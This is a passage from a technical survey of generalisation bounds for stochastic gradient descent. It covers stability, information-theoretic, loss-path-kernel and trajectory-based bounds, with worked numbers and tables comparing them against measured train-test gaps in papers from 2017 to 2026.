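Hardt and colleagues remove one of these overestimates for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least γ in every direction. Each step on an example that both datasets share then shrinks the distance between the two runs' parameters by a constant factor, so the bound becomes 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts.

### When the loss is not convex

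A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, so a step on a shared example can push the runs apart. For the concave loss −βw²/2, one step multiplies the distance between them by 1 + ηβ. Smoothness limits how fast the gradient changes, which rules out a larger factor but doesn't guarantee a smaller one, so the proof has to allow for 1 + ηβ at every step. With η = 0.1 and β = 10, the distance could double at each step and be about a million times larger after 20 steps.

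Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain why this dictates the step sizes. The product of the factors is about exp(β(η₁ + … + η_T)). For this product to grow only as a power of T, the step sizes must sum to at most a constant multiple of ln T, so the t-th step has to be of order 1/t.

Hardt and colleagues accept that restriction and add one more observation. SGD usually takes many steps before it reaches the differing example, and until then the two runs are identical. The probability that it has appeared within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. The proof gives up on that case, allowing a loss difference of 1 for a loss between 0 and 1, and follows the growth only from step t₀ onwards, when the steps are already small. With step sizes of at most c/t and the best choice of t₀, this gives

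$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,\left(2cL^2\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}\,T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}.$$

With L = 10, β = 10, c = 0.1 and one pass over 50,000 examples, the best t₀ is about 1,000 steps and the bound is about 0.04, which is informative. But the bound is small because the weights can hardly move during this run. The step sizes 0.1/t add up to only 1.14 over the epoch, while a constant step size of 0.1 would add up to 5,000.

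Ma and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with step sizes proportional to 1/t and to 1/√t. The network trained faster and reached better accuracy with the 1/√t schedule. They proved a bound that allows these larger steps for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to some power H. The predicted classes of such a network depend only on the direction of its weight vector w, so Ma and colleagues project the training trajectory onto a sphere, where a step of size η becomes a step of size η‖w‖^(H − 2). For H = 3, steps of order 1/√t become steps of order 1/t on the sphere if the weight norm ‖w‖ also falls in proportion to 1/√t.

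The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the training loss never falls below half of the lowest achievable population loss. This excludes interpolation, where a network fits every training example, including those with noisy labels. Many image classifiers reach interpolation, so the theorem does not cover the end of their training.

### A bound of 20 after one epoch

With batch size 1 and a constant step size η, training for E epochs takes nE steps. The step sizes add up to ηnE, so the n cancels the 1/n factor in the convex bound, leaving 2L²ηE. More data do not reduce this bound, because each extra example adds a step to every epoch.

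With L = 10 and η = 0.1, the bound is 20 after one epoch. Cross-entropy for a uniform guess among ten classes is 2.3, so a gap of 20 in that loss tells the user nothing. Now suppose that the squared gradient norm measured during training is typically 0.05, and put this number in the place of L² = 100:

| Epochs | With L² = 100 | With 0.05 in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.1 |
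| 200 | 4,000 | 2 |

The replacement makes the result 2,000 times smaller, and for short runs it looks like a useful bound. After 200 epochs the result is too large again because the sum of step sizes keeps growing.

Larger batches lower the bound in proportion to their size. A batch of b examples is b times as likely to contain the differing example, but that example's gradient counts for only 1/b of the step. These two effects cancel, and an epoch has 1/b as many steps, so the bound becomes 2L²ηE/b. With batches of 128, this is 0.16 per epoch, or 31 after 200 epochs. Shrinking the step size as the dataset grows also lowers the bound. With η = 1/√n, batch size 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.89 after one epoch.

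The right-hand column of the table is not a theorem, because the gradients measured during training correspond to only part of one of the two factors of L. The first factor bounds the step on the example that differs between the two runs, and one run's version of that example is outside the actual training set. The second converts the distance between the two runs' weights into a difference in loss, so it depends on the gradient on a fresh example, at weights between those of the two runs. A network close to interpolation has tiny gradients on its training examples but can have large ones on examples that it gets wrong. Both factors are also random and may be large at the same time, in which case the average of their product is larger than the product of their averages.

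Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a chosen limit, has the same problem. Hardt and colleagues point out that it limits L directly, but it does so only for the updates. If the limit is 1 and the loss still has L = 10, the two factors of L in the bound become 1 and 10. The bound per epoch is then 2, instead of the 0.2 it would be if both were 1, and even this assumes that clipped steps on shared examples don't push the runs apart.

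### Loss values in place of L

One valid way to remove L is to bound the gradient by the loss. A non-negative β-smooth loss satisfies ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2βℓ, because otherwise a gradient step could make the loss negative. With β = 10 and a loss of 0.005 on some example, the squared gradient norm is at most 0.1. Small losses during training therefore imply small updates.

Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, build on this property. They use a weaker notion of stability than Hardt and colleagues: the squared distance between the weights of neighbouring runs, averaged over the data and over which example changes. For any ρ > 0,

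$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\,R_S+\frac{\beta+\rho}{2}\,\times\,\text{average squared distance}.$$

The training loss R_S replaces L in converting distance into loss. If R_S is near zero, ρ can be small and the squared distance determines the bound.

Momentum is a common variant of SGD that moves along a running sum of past gradients, in which each gradient counts μ times as much as the one after it. Hardt and colleagues had conjectured that momentum speeds up training but might worsen generalisation. Lei and colleagues show that for smooth convex losses, momentum increases the stability bound by a factor of order 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2), about 32 for the usual μ = 0.9. The result holds for both standard forms of momentum, but the convexity assumption excludes deep networks. Ma and colleagues also extend their result for homogeneous networks to losses without a Lipschitz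 constant.

### Measured gradients and real noise

A generalisation bound can include measured gradient norms if the training algorithm adds noise to the weights. *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning* (Li, Luo and Qiao, 2019) studies gradient descent that adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_t to each weight at step t.

Their proof again compares two runs, but one of them has a blank example, whose gradient is always zero, in place of a real example z. From the same weights, the next position in each run is a Gaussian cloud. The clouds have the same width, and their centres are η‖∇ℓ(w, z)‖/n apart, because the example has weight 1/n in the full gradient. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance:

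$$\frac{\eta_t^2\,\|\nabla\ell(w,z)\|^2}{2\,n^2\sigma_t^2}.$$

The divergences of the individual steps add up to the divergence between the two whole runs. For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{2}{n}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\eta_1^2}{\sigma_1^2}\,g_1+\dots+\frac{\eta_T^2}{\sigma_T^2}\,g_T\right]},$$

where g_t is the squared gradient norm at the weights just before step t, averaged over the training examples. The gradient norm enters only at weights that training visits, because the proof compares the runs from the same starting point at each step and never has to follow them as they drift apart. Late in training the gradients are small, so the bound hardly grows. The same comparison also avoids the exponential growth of the non-convex stability proof.

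Li and colleagues used noise of σ = 0.2η in their experiments. With 10,000 examples, 10,000 steps and g_t = 0.05, the formula gives 0.022. Replacing the measured norm with L² = 100 gives 1.0, the largest gap possible for a loss between 0 and 1. Using the measured norm therefore makes the bound 45 times smaller, compared with 2,000 times in the worked example above, because the norm is under a square root here.

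The bound divides by the size of the noise, so halving the noise doubles the bound, and ordinary gradient descent, which adds no noise, gets no guarantee. Noise of 0.2η per weight is already large. In a network with a million weights, it moves the weight vector by about 200η per step, while a gradient of squared norm 0.05 moves it by 0.22η. Because the noise spreads over all directions, its component along the gradient is only about as large as the gradient step, so the network can still learn, but more slowly. Li and colleagues suggest that the small noise in their experiments may be one reason their bound exceeds the true gap, and report that larger noise made fitting random labels very slow.

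For random batches the proof is harder, because the next position is drawn from a mixture of noise clouds, one for each possible batch. The constant rises from 2 to about 5.7, and the noise on each weight must be at least 14ηL. The worst-case L is therefore absent from the formula but still present in its conditions. With noise of 0.2η, the condition holds only if L is below 0.015. Li and colleagues show that the largest gradient norm at the current weights can replace L in the condition, and that noise of 1.4ηL is enough if the constant rises to about 60.

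They also prove a bound that stays finite however long training lasts, for an idealised continuous version of the algorithm with weight decay. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound contains the factor exp(4κ), where κ grows as the noise falls. At κ = 10 this factor is about 10¹⁷, so the bound is useful only with very strong noise.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

Information-theoretic bounds make it possible to keep the noise out of the algorithm. Their starting point is the inequality

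$$|\text{expected gap}|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\,I(W;S)}{n}},$$

where s is at most 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1. I(W; S) is the mutual information between the trained weights and the training set: how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the weights reveal one nat per training example, the bound is 0.71. To certify a gap of 0.14 they may reveal only 0.04 nats per example, while a random label among ten classes carries 2.3.

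For plain SGD the mutual information can be infinite, since exact real-valued weights can encode the data in their digits. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore imagine a noisy copy of the run. The copy takes the same gradient steps as the real run, with the gradients computed at the real weights, and adds Gaussian noise after each one. At the end it equals the trained weights plus all the noise so far. Neu and colleagues apply the inequality to the copy, then add the difference in loss between the copy and the real network:

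$$|\text{expected gap}|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{4s^2}{n}\left(\frac{\eta_1^2}{\sigma_1^2}\,\mathbb{E}[V_1+G_1]+\dots+\frac{\eta_T^2}{\sigma_T^2}\,\mathbb{E}[V_T+G_T]\right)}\;+\;\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_{S'}-\Delta_S\right]\right|.$$

V_t is the squared distance between the batch gradient and the population gradient, and G_t is the squared change in the population gradient when the accumulated noise shifts the weights. Δ_S and Δ_S′ are the changes in average loss on the training set S and on a fresh sample S′ when the accumulated noise shifts the final weights. The second term of the bound is small if the network is in a flat region, where moving the weights hardly changes the loss.

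More noise makes the copy less informative about the data but raises its loss. The bound holds for every noise schedule fixed in advance, so the user can look for the one that gives the smallest value. Because of the difference between S and S′ in the last term, evaluating it in full requires fresh examples or an extra assumption.

The proof overestimates in several places. It bounds the information in the final weights by the information in the whole path. It compares the training run with a second one on independent data and splits the difference into four pieces, which introduces a factor of 4. Neu and colleagues note that the distance it uses to compare two noisy distributions can be positive even when the distributions are identical.

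The largest part of the bound is G_t. If the loss is β-smooth everywhere, G_t can reach β²d times the accumulated noise variance, where d is the number of weights. The accumulated variance is proportional to the variance of a single step, so σ cancels in the ratio of the two and no choice of σ makes this part small. For one pass over 50,000 examples with η = 0.1, β = 10 and a million weights, it comes to about 158,000. Under these assumptions, Neu and colleagues need step sizes of order 1/n to get a bound that vanishes for small batches, and the bound then falls as slowly as n^(−1/3). G_t measured along a real run can be far smaller than this limit.

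*On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (Wang and Mao, 2021) eliminates G_t by comparing each batch gradient with one fixed vector, the average gradient on training examples over all training sets. This comparison does not need a second noisy run. The remaining quantity, called gradient dispersion, is the expected squared distance from that vector. It usually falls late in training, while G_t rises because the noise accumulates.

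Removing G_t also lets them solve for the best noise level. If σ is the noise at each step, the information term has the form a/σ and the flatness term the form bσ². Their sum is smallest at σ³ = a/(2b), and substituting this gives

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{s^2\,T}{n}\;\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr}H]\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t^2\,\mathbb{E}[V_t]\right)^{1/3},$$

where V_t is now the dispersion and tr H is the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all directions. The formula assumes that adding noise to the final weights does not lower the population loss on average.

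Every quantity in this bound can be measured, but it shares a defect with the stability bound because T grows in proportion to n when the number of epochs is fixed. T appears twice here, once in front of the sum and once in it, so doubling the data raises the bound by 26% if dispersion, curvature, step size and batch size stay the same.

### Fitting the noise to the loss surface

In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another mismatch when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. As the batches became smaller, the true gap fell but Wang and Mao's bound rose. The flatness term partly followed the gap, but the term that sums gradient variance along the run did not.

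These bounds are loose partly because the imagined noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas trained networks have a few sharply curved directions and many flat ones. Noise of variance 0.0001 along a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.005, and so does noise of variance 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01. Giving the noise 10,000 times the variance in the flat directions would therefore hide much more about the data for the same increase in loss. Neu and colleagues had already allowed the noise to differ in strength between directions, but those strengths had to be the same for every run.

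Peng and colleagues let the perturbation depend on the whole training run, including the training set and the final weights. They can then optimise it separately for each run, and the average of separate minima is never larger than the minimum of the average. Their bound is small if the final weights vary little between runs along the sharp directions. For ResNet-18 it stays within a few percentage points of the true gap and follows it as the batch size changes, a large improvement over earlier bounds of this type. It still limits only the expected gap, and estimating the variation of the final weights requires training several networks independently.

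Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, allows a more limited adaptation, in which the noise at each step may depend on earlier weights, batches and gradients but not on anything later. This suits optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step according to its past gradients. However, the adapted noise carries information about the training data, and the proof must compare it with reference noise that does not. The bound therefore contains an extra term for the difference between the two, which disappears only in special cases, such as when the noise schedule is fixed beforehand.

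### The loss path kernel

*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that uses measured gradients, needs no noise, and holds with high probability instead of on average. It applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the full training set in the limit of infinitely small steps, so training time T corresponds to step size times number of steps.

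Under gradient flow, the loss on any example z changes at a rate that depends on how well its gradient lines up with the gradients of the training examples. Adding up these changes over time gives

$$\ell(w_T,z)=\ell(w_0,z)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_T(z,z_i),\qquad K_T(z,z')=\int_0^T\nabla\ell(w_t,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z')\,dt.$$

Chen and colleagues call K_T the loss path kernel. A kernel measures how similar two examples are, and under this one, two examples are similar if reducing the loss on one also reduced it on the other during training. The trained network's loss is the initial loss plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. When the kernel is fixed, a classical result bounds the Rademacher complexity of such sums, which is a measure of how well a class of functions can match random signs. The bound is the function's norm times the square root of the summed self-similarities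 K(zᵢ, zᵢ), divided by n.

For the loss path kernel, both factors have a simple meaning. The squared norm equals the fall in training loss during the run, because under gradient flow the training loss falls at a rate equal to its squared gradient norm. The self-similarity of an example is its squared gradient norm added up over time. Doubling the complexity, as the standard theorem requires, gives the leading term

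$$\Gamma=\frac{2}{n}\,\sqrt{R_S(w_0)-R_S(w_T)}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^T\|\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i)\|^2\,dt}\,.$$

With T = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, Γ is about 0.06 if the training loss falls by 1 and every squared gradient norm is 0.05. Replacing 0.05 with L² = 100 raises Γ to 2.8.

The classical limit, however, needs a kernel chosen before seeing the data, and this one comes out of training. An earlier bound from the same line of work took the largest value over the kernels of all possible training sets, which nobody can compute. The new proof uses stability to show that different training sets usually lead to similar kernels, so that the class of functions to cover is much smaller. For a loss between 0 and 1 that is L-Lipschitz and β-smooth in the weights, the full statement is that with probability at least 1 − δ

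$$R(w_T)-R_S(w_T)\;\le\;\Gamma+\varepsilon+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term is 0.037 for 50,000 examples and 0.12 for 4,000, at 95% confidence. The remainder ε covers the differences between kernels. In the non-convex case the distance between neighbouring runs may grow as exp(βT), and ε is then the smaller of two quantities, one of order exp(T/2)/n^(3/4) and the other of order √(T/n). Its size depends on how training time scales with the number of examples, leaving out logarithmic factors:

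| Training loss | T constant | T ≈ ln √n | T ≈ √n | T ≈ n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/4) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) |
| Convex | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/4) | n^(−1/4) | constant |
| Non-convex | n^(−3/4) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | constant |

For 50,000 examples, ln √n is 5.4, and step sizes of 0.1 add up to that after 54 steps. Beyond roughly that point, ε for a neural network is of the same order as the limit that Chen and colleagues derive for Γ. In the numerical example, √(T/n) is 0.14, more than twice Γ, and it must still be multiplied by constants that the theorem does not give. Those constants come from estimates that contain L and β, so the complete bound still depends on the worst case, even though Γ depends only on measured gradients. The measured curves that Chen and colleagues compare with the gap show Γ alone.

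Under gradient flow, Γ also cannot follow a gap that narrows, because the training loss never rises and the integral never shrinks, so Γ can only grow or level off. It levels off if the gradients vanish fast enough, as they do in very wide networks trained on a squared loss. For these networks, Chen and colleagues bound Γ by a quantity that stays finite as T grows but does not have to be small. If the average squared error at the start is 1, the limit of this quantity for long training is at least 1.4.

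For SGD, Chen and colleagues sum a similar product over batches taken in a fixed order, and the remainder becomes a term of order T/√n, where T is the number of batches. One epoch of 390 batches on 50,000 examples gives T/√n = 1.7. Unless the unstated constants are well below 1, this term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible gap for a loss between 0 and 1, whatever the value of Γ.

### The largest gap along the path

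These bounds all apply to the weights at one chosen step. Someone monitoring a training run may also want to bound the largest gap during the run. Bounding the expected gap at every step is not enough, because the gap peaks at different steps in different runs, so the average of each run's largest gap is higher than the expected gap at any single step.

High-probability bounds extend easily to many checkpoints. To cover all of 200 checkpoints, one divides the allowed failure probability by 200, as in the union bound for many classifiers. This raises 0.037 to 0.043 in the last term of the bound by Chen and colleagues. The other terms then apply at each checkpoint with the gradients measured up to that point.

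For information-theoretic bounds, one needs the information in the whole path instead of the information in the final weights. The proofs for noisy training already bound the larger quantity and then discard the surplus. A union bound over T checkpoints inside the standard proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\max_{t\le T}\,\mathrm{gap}(w_t)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\left(I(W_1,\dots,W_T;S)+\ln T\right)}{n}}.$$

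Making the bound hold at every step adds only a ln T term, which for 10,000 steps and 50,000 examples would by itself allow a train-test gap of 0.01. If the noise exists only in the proof, the correction for moving from the noisy copy back to the real weights must also hold at every checkpoint, including early ones where the loss may be steep.

Li and colleagues bound the divergence between whole training runs, so their generalisation bound applies to any fixed rule that turns the weights along a run into a model, such as averaging all of them or only the most recent ones. They list this generality among the likely reasons why the bound is larger than the gap at the last step, since it must also hold for every other such rule.

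## Bounds plotted against the gap over training epochs

Gradient-norm bounds are sums over training steps, so experimenters can compute them after every epoch and plot them against the measured gap. Norm-based bounds depend only on the current weights, so experimenters can plot them the same way.

The gap in error rate usually stops growing soon after interpolation, because the training error is already zero and the predictions on new data hardly change. The gap in cross-entropy can keep growing for much longer. Suppose a two-class network gets 10% of its test examples wrong, each by a margin of 5. These mistakes add about 0.5 to the test loss. If further training doubles every output, the predictions stay the same and the training loss shrinks, but the mistakes now add 1.0. A measure can therefore follow one of these gaps but not the other.

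### The Lipschitz constant on true and random labels

In 2017, Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both runs used plain SGD with a step size of 0.01, without weight decay or batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size). For each epoch they plotted the gap in error rate and the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is the main factor of their spectral margin bound and an upper limit on the input Lipschitz constant.

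The product correlated closely with the gap, and both were larger for random labels. The Euclidean length of the weight vector did not correlate closely with the gap. Bartlett and colleagues took the larger product on random labels as a sign that SGD finds more complex functions for harder tasks.

The plot does not show how large the bound is relative to the gap, because Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the product so that its curve for random labels meets the curve of the gap. They also left out the full bound's correction factor, constants and logarithms, which together multiplied the result by almost 190,000 in the ten-layer example.

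The curves also differ in shape late in training, when the gap levelled off but the product kept growing. Cross-entropy promotes this growth because training can always lower the loss a little by enlarging the outputs, which takes larger weights. For two classes, a correct prediction has a loss of 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

Dividing the product by the margin, as the full bound does, removed the growth and produced a curve that decays over the epochs. This is an improvement once the gap has stopped growing, but the curve does not match the gap's rise in the early epochs. Bartlett and colleagues also plotted the distribution of normalised margins over all training images at several epochs, and it stabilised even though the weights kept growing.

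### Weight norms after interpolation

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether measures of this kind stay constant once the classifier stops changing. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, which contains small images of clothing in ten classes, and marked the first epoch with 100% training accuracy. They then kept training and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate.

Their main example is a version of the path norm. They square every weight, feed the network an all-ones input, add up the outputs, divide by the number of training examples and take the square root. A second version also divides by a low percentile of the training margins, so that a few outliers do not determine the result.

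| Optimiser and learning rate | Interpolation | Path norm |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about epoch 27 | near 500, then slowly falling |
| Adam, 0.01 | about epoch 114 | rises from about 0.01 to 1, including after interpolation |
| Adam, 0.001 | not stated | drops quickly, then rises moderately after interpolation |

The test error stayed on a similar scale in all three runs, but after interpolation the path norm moved in opposite directions under two optimisers. It also differed by a factor of several hundred between the first two runs, so anyone who used it to compare them would expect a very large difference in generalisation.

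Zhang and Louis suggest that cross-entropy keeps enlarging the outputs after interpolation and that Adam amplifies this more than SGD does. This can be only part of the explanation, because under Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm divided by the margin rose along with the path norm. If the weights had grown only in ways that multiplied all outputs by the same factor, the margins would have grown by that factor too, and the ratio would have stayed constant.

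Normalisation layers could account for some of the difference. If a layer rescales its input to a standard size, multiplying the weights before it by ten leaves the network's outputs and margins unchanged. The norm of those weights still grows tenfold, and dividing by the margin cannot correct for this.

For networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of their weights, Zhang and Louis also prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay. After t steps, the weights in the second run are larger by a factor of α to the power −t, for some α below 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, the theorem allows α = 0.9995, and the weights are about 149 times larger after 10,000 steps. The two runs have identical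 training and test curves, but a measure based on the size of the weights grows exponentially in the second run relative to the first.

They repeated the optimiser comparison for other measures, always with a learning rate of 0.01. After interpolation, the measures behaved as follows:

| Measure | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | flat | rises |
| Distance from initialisation (Frobenius norm) | flat | rises |
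| Distance from initialisation (spectral norm) | falls slightly | drifts upwards |
| Several measures taken from PAC-Bayes bounds | flat | most rise slowly |
| Inverse of the margin | flat | flat, slightly higher |
| Measure based on the number of parameters | constant | constant |

A measure can stay flat after interpolation without following the gap. The number of parameters, for example, never changes, so it can't show when the gap opens. The table is therefore more useful for ruling measures out than for confirming them. The optimiser is not the only influence on behaviour late in training, because the weights of Bartlett and colleagues' AlexNet, which had no normalisation layers, kept growing under plain SGD.

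### Gradient norms summed over the run

Measures that add up gradient norms avoid part of this problem. Once a network fits its training examples confidently, their gradients are small, so the sum almost stops growing even if it isn't divided by the margin.

Chen and colleagues tested this by plotting only Γ, the leading term of their bound for gradient flow, alongside the difference between test and training loss for several sizes of network and dataset.

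| Network | Training data | Learning rate | Batch size | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 400 hidden units | 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs | 0.01 | all images | 8,000 steps |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | all of CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 128 | 50 epochs |
| Two layers, 1,000 hidden units | all of CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 128 | 100 epochs |
| Two layers, 1,000 hidden units | all of MNIST | 0.1 | 200 | 10 epochs |

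In the run on cats and dogs, Γ and the gap both rose at first and then levelled off. In the CIFAR-10 runs with small batches, the networks first learned useful features and then overfitted, and Γ followed the growing gap. The MNIST run overfitted less, and Chen and colleagues again report a good match between the two. They show the agreement in curves and describe it in words, but give no correlation coefficient or ratio of Γ to the gap.

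The paper compares Γ with the 2017 spectral margin bound, which comes to 12,557.3 for the trained network on cats and dogs. That bound is useless here because it limits an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. Γ is far smaller, but that does not make it close to the gap. The relevant threshold is 0.69, the logistic loss of a random guess between two classes. The run lasted 8,000 steps of 0.01, or 80 units of training time. If the training loss fell from 0.69 to almost zero, Γ stays below 0.69 only if the squared gradient norm of a training example averages less than about 8.6 over the run.

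The curves have similar shapes partly because Γ can never fall and the gap also rises during most of a run. Many other quantities would rise too, including the number of steps. The levelling off on cats and dogs is better evidence, as is a test with label noise. Chen and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, and both Γ and the gap increased with that share because a network needs larger gradients to fit wrong labels.

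Chen and colleagues suggest monitoring Γ to decide when to stop training, without using test data. For this to work, Γ must match the gap in size as well as in the shape of its curve. Suppose the training loss falls by 0.10 in each epoch and the gap grows by 0.05, so the test loss falls by 0.05. If Γ is four times the gap, it grows by 0.20 per epoch. The training loss plus Γ then rises by 0.10, and a rule based on that sum would stop training while the test loss was still falling.

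### The gap added by each step

Two years earlier, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators*, derived a similar quantity by following the gap one update at a time. The final gap equals the initial gap, which is zero on average, plus the change in the gap at every step. When the step is small, this change is roughly the movement of the weights multiplied by the difference between the population gradient and the training gradient. An adapted Rademacher argument then bounds the sum of these changes. The part of the bound that depends on the run is

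$$C_T=\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t}\big(R_S(w_t)-R_S(w_{t+1})\big)\,\frac{G_t}{\|\nabla R_S(w_t)\|},$$

where R_S is the training loss and G_t is the root mean square of the gradient norms of the individual training examples. (Fu and colleagues write the last factor with the covariance of the gradients, which gives the same number.) Each reduction in training loss therefore adds to C in proportion to how much the examples' gradients cancel when averaged. Suppose there are 50,000 examples and their gradients are typically ten times as long as the average gradient. Lowering the training loss by 0.1 then adds about 0.009 to C. If the ratio is 100, the same reduction adds 0.09.

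Under gradient flow, C becomes 2/√n times the integral of ‖∇R_S‖·G over time. Γ contains the same two factors, but squares and integrates each separately, then multiplies the square roots of the two integrals. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C is never larger than Γ on the same run.

Fu and colleagues trained VGG13, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and compared C with the gap in loss. The two differed early in training but then followed similar trends, and the training loss plus C resembled the test loss. C rose slowly at first for each unit of training loss removed and much faster later, which suggests that the last reductions in training loss increased the gap the most. In further experiments, each averaged over three runs, C and the gap both rose with label noise. C also followed the learning rate's effect on the gap when the learning rate was small.

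The complete bound multiplies C by two more factors, which Fu and colleagues left out of these plots. One contains the largest ratio of the population gradient's norm to the training gradient's norm during the run. They estimated this ratio with fresh data on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. It stayed near 1 early in training, then increased once the training loss was small. This factor therefore grows when the gap is usually largest, so the complete bound would rise more steeply than C. For strongly overfitted networks, Fu and colleagues give a separate theorem with a weaker assumption.

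One paper evaluated its complete bound only on a small linear model trained on 100 examples drawn from a Gaussian distribution. After 200 epochs the train-test gap was 1.49 and the paper's bound was 3.62, about 2.4 times as large. The bound for non-convex losses by Hardt and colleagues gave 4.04, and a later stability bound gave 4,417. The comparison with Hardt's bound is imperfect because that theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, which rules out a gap of 1.49.

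### A differential equation for the gap

Bounds that sum positive terms cannot represent effects that shrink the gap during training. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yang and Chaudhari, 2025) replaces the sum with a differential equation that includes a term that shrinks the gap. This gives an estimate of the gap rather than a bound, so it can be too low as well as too high.

Like the stability proofs, their derivation compares neighbouring runs, but it removes an example instead of replacing it. One run trains on all n examples and reaches weights w at time t. Another starts from the same weights, trains without example zᵢ and reaches w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾. Averaged over all examples, the difference in loss on the missing example is

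$$\Delta(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(w^{(-i)}_t,z_i\big)-\ell\big(w_t,z_i\big)\Big].$$

As in the stability proofs, the average of this difference measures the gap, but here one of the two runs has only n − 1 examples. If more data never raise the expected population loss and never lower the expected training loss, the expected value of Δ lies between the expected gaps for n and n − 1 examples, which are almost equal when n is large.

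The loss on zᵢ falls at different rates in the two runs, partly because they are at different weights and partly because they use different training sets. Averaging over the examples gives

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-c(t)\,\Delta(t)+\varepsilon(t),\qquad \varepsilon(t)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma(t)}{n-1},\qquad \Delta(0)=0.$$

The trace tr Σ is the average squared distance of the examples' gradients from their mean. Yang and Chaudhari call ε the perturbation, since it pushes neighbouring runs apart, and c the contraction, since it pulls them back together when it is positive. The solution is

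$$\Delta(t)=\int_0^t \varepsilon(s)\,\exp\!\left(-\int_s^t c(u)\,du\right)ds.$$

The contribution to the gap from time s therefore fades as training continues. With 50,000 examples, a constant tr Σ of 5 and a constant c of 0.002, the perturbation is 0.0001 and Δ levels off at 0.0001/0.002 = 0.05. Without contraction, Δ would reach 1.0 at time 10,000 and keep growing. The stability proof for convex losses effectively sets c to zero, and the proof for non-convex losses has to allow for runs that move apart exponentially, which corresponds to a negative c.

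Yang and Chaudhari measured c in a small two-layer network trained on 50,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. It was positive for most of training, and both c and ε decreased over time. The decrease in c comes from the shape of the loss surface. Over 10 units of time, the difference between two runs shrinks to 0.005% of its starting value in a direction with curvature 1, but only to 99% in a direction with curvature 0.001. The difference that remains late in training therefore lies mostly in flat directions, where the runs converge slowly. However, the training gradients are also small by then, so they push the runs apart only slightly.

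### The estimate compared with measured losses

Retraining the network once for each left-out example would take 50,000 runs, so Yang and Chaudhari left out groups of examples. For the digits, they trained 100 extra copies, each without a different set of 100 images. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 2,000 images, they left out 10 images at a time, again with 100 copies. They trained with full-batch gradient descent, except in one experiment with SGD. On the digits, the measured gap, the average over the retrained copies and the solution of the equation stayed close together throughout training. They agreed slightly less well on CIFAR-10.

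Yang and Chaudhari estimate the test loss at the end of training by adding the training loss to their estimate of the gap. The errors below are calculated from the losses they report.

| Network | Data | Estimated test loss | Measured test loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | even or odd digit, 50,000 images | 0.052 | 0.045 | +16% |
| Two layers | ten digits, 1,100 images | 0.47 | 0.45 | +4% |
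| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | ten digits, 1,100 images | 0.24 | 0.20 | +20% |
| Two layers, trained by SGD | ten digits, 1,100 images | 0.43 | 0.42 | +2% |
| Two layers | two-class CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | 0.597 | 0.580 | +3% |
| WRN-10-2 (residual network) | two-class CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | 0.554 | 0.546 | +1% |
| ViT-small (transformer) | two-class CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | 0.529 | 0.546 | −3% |

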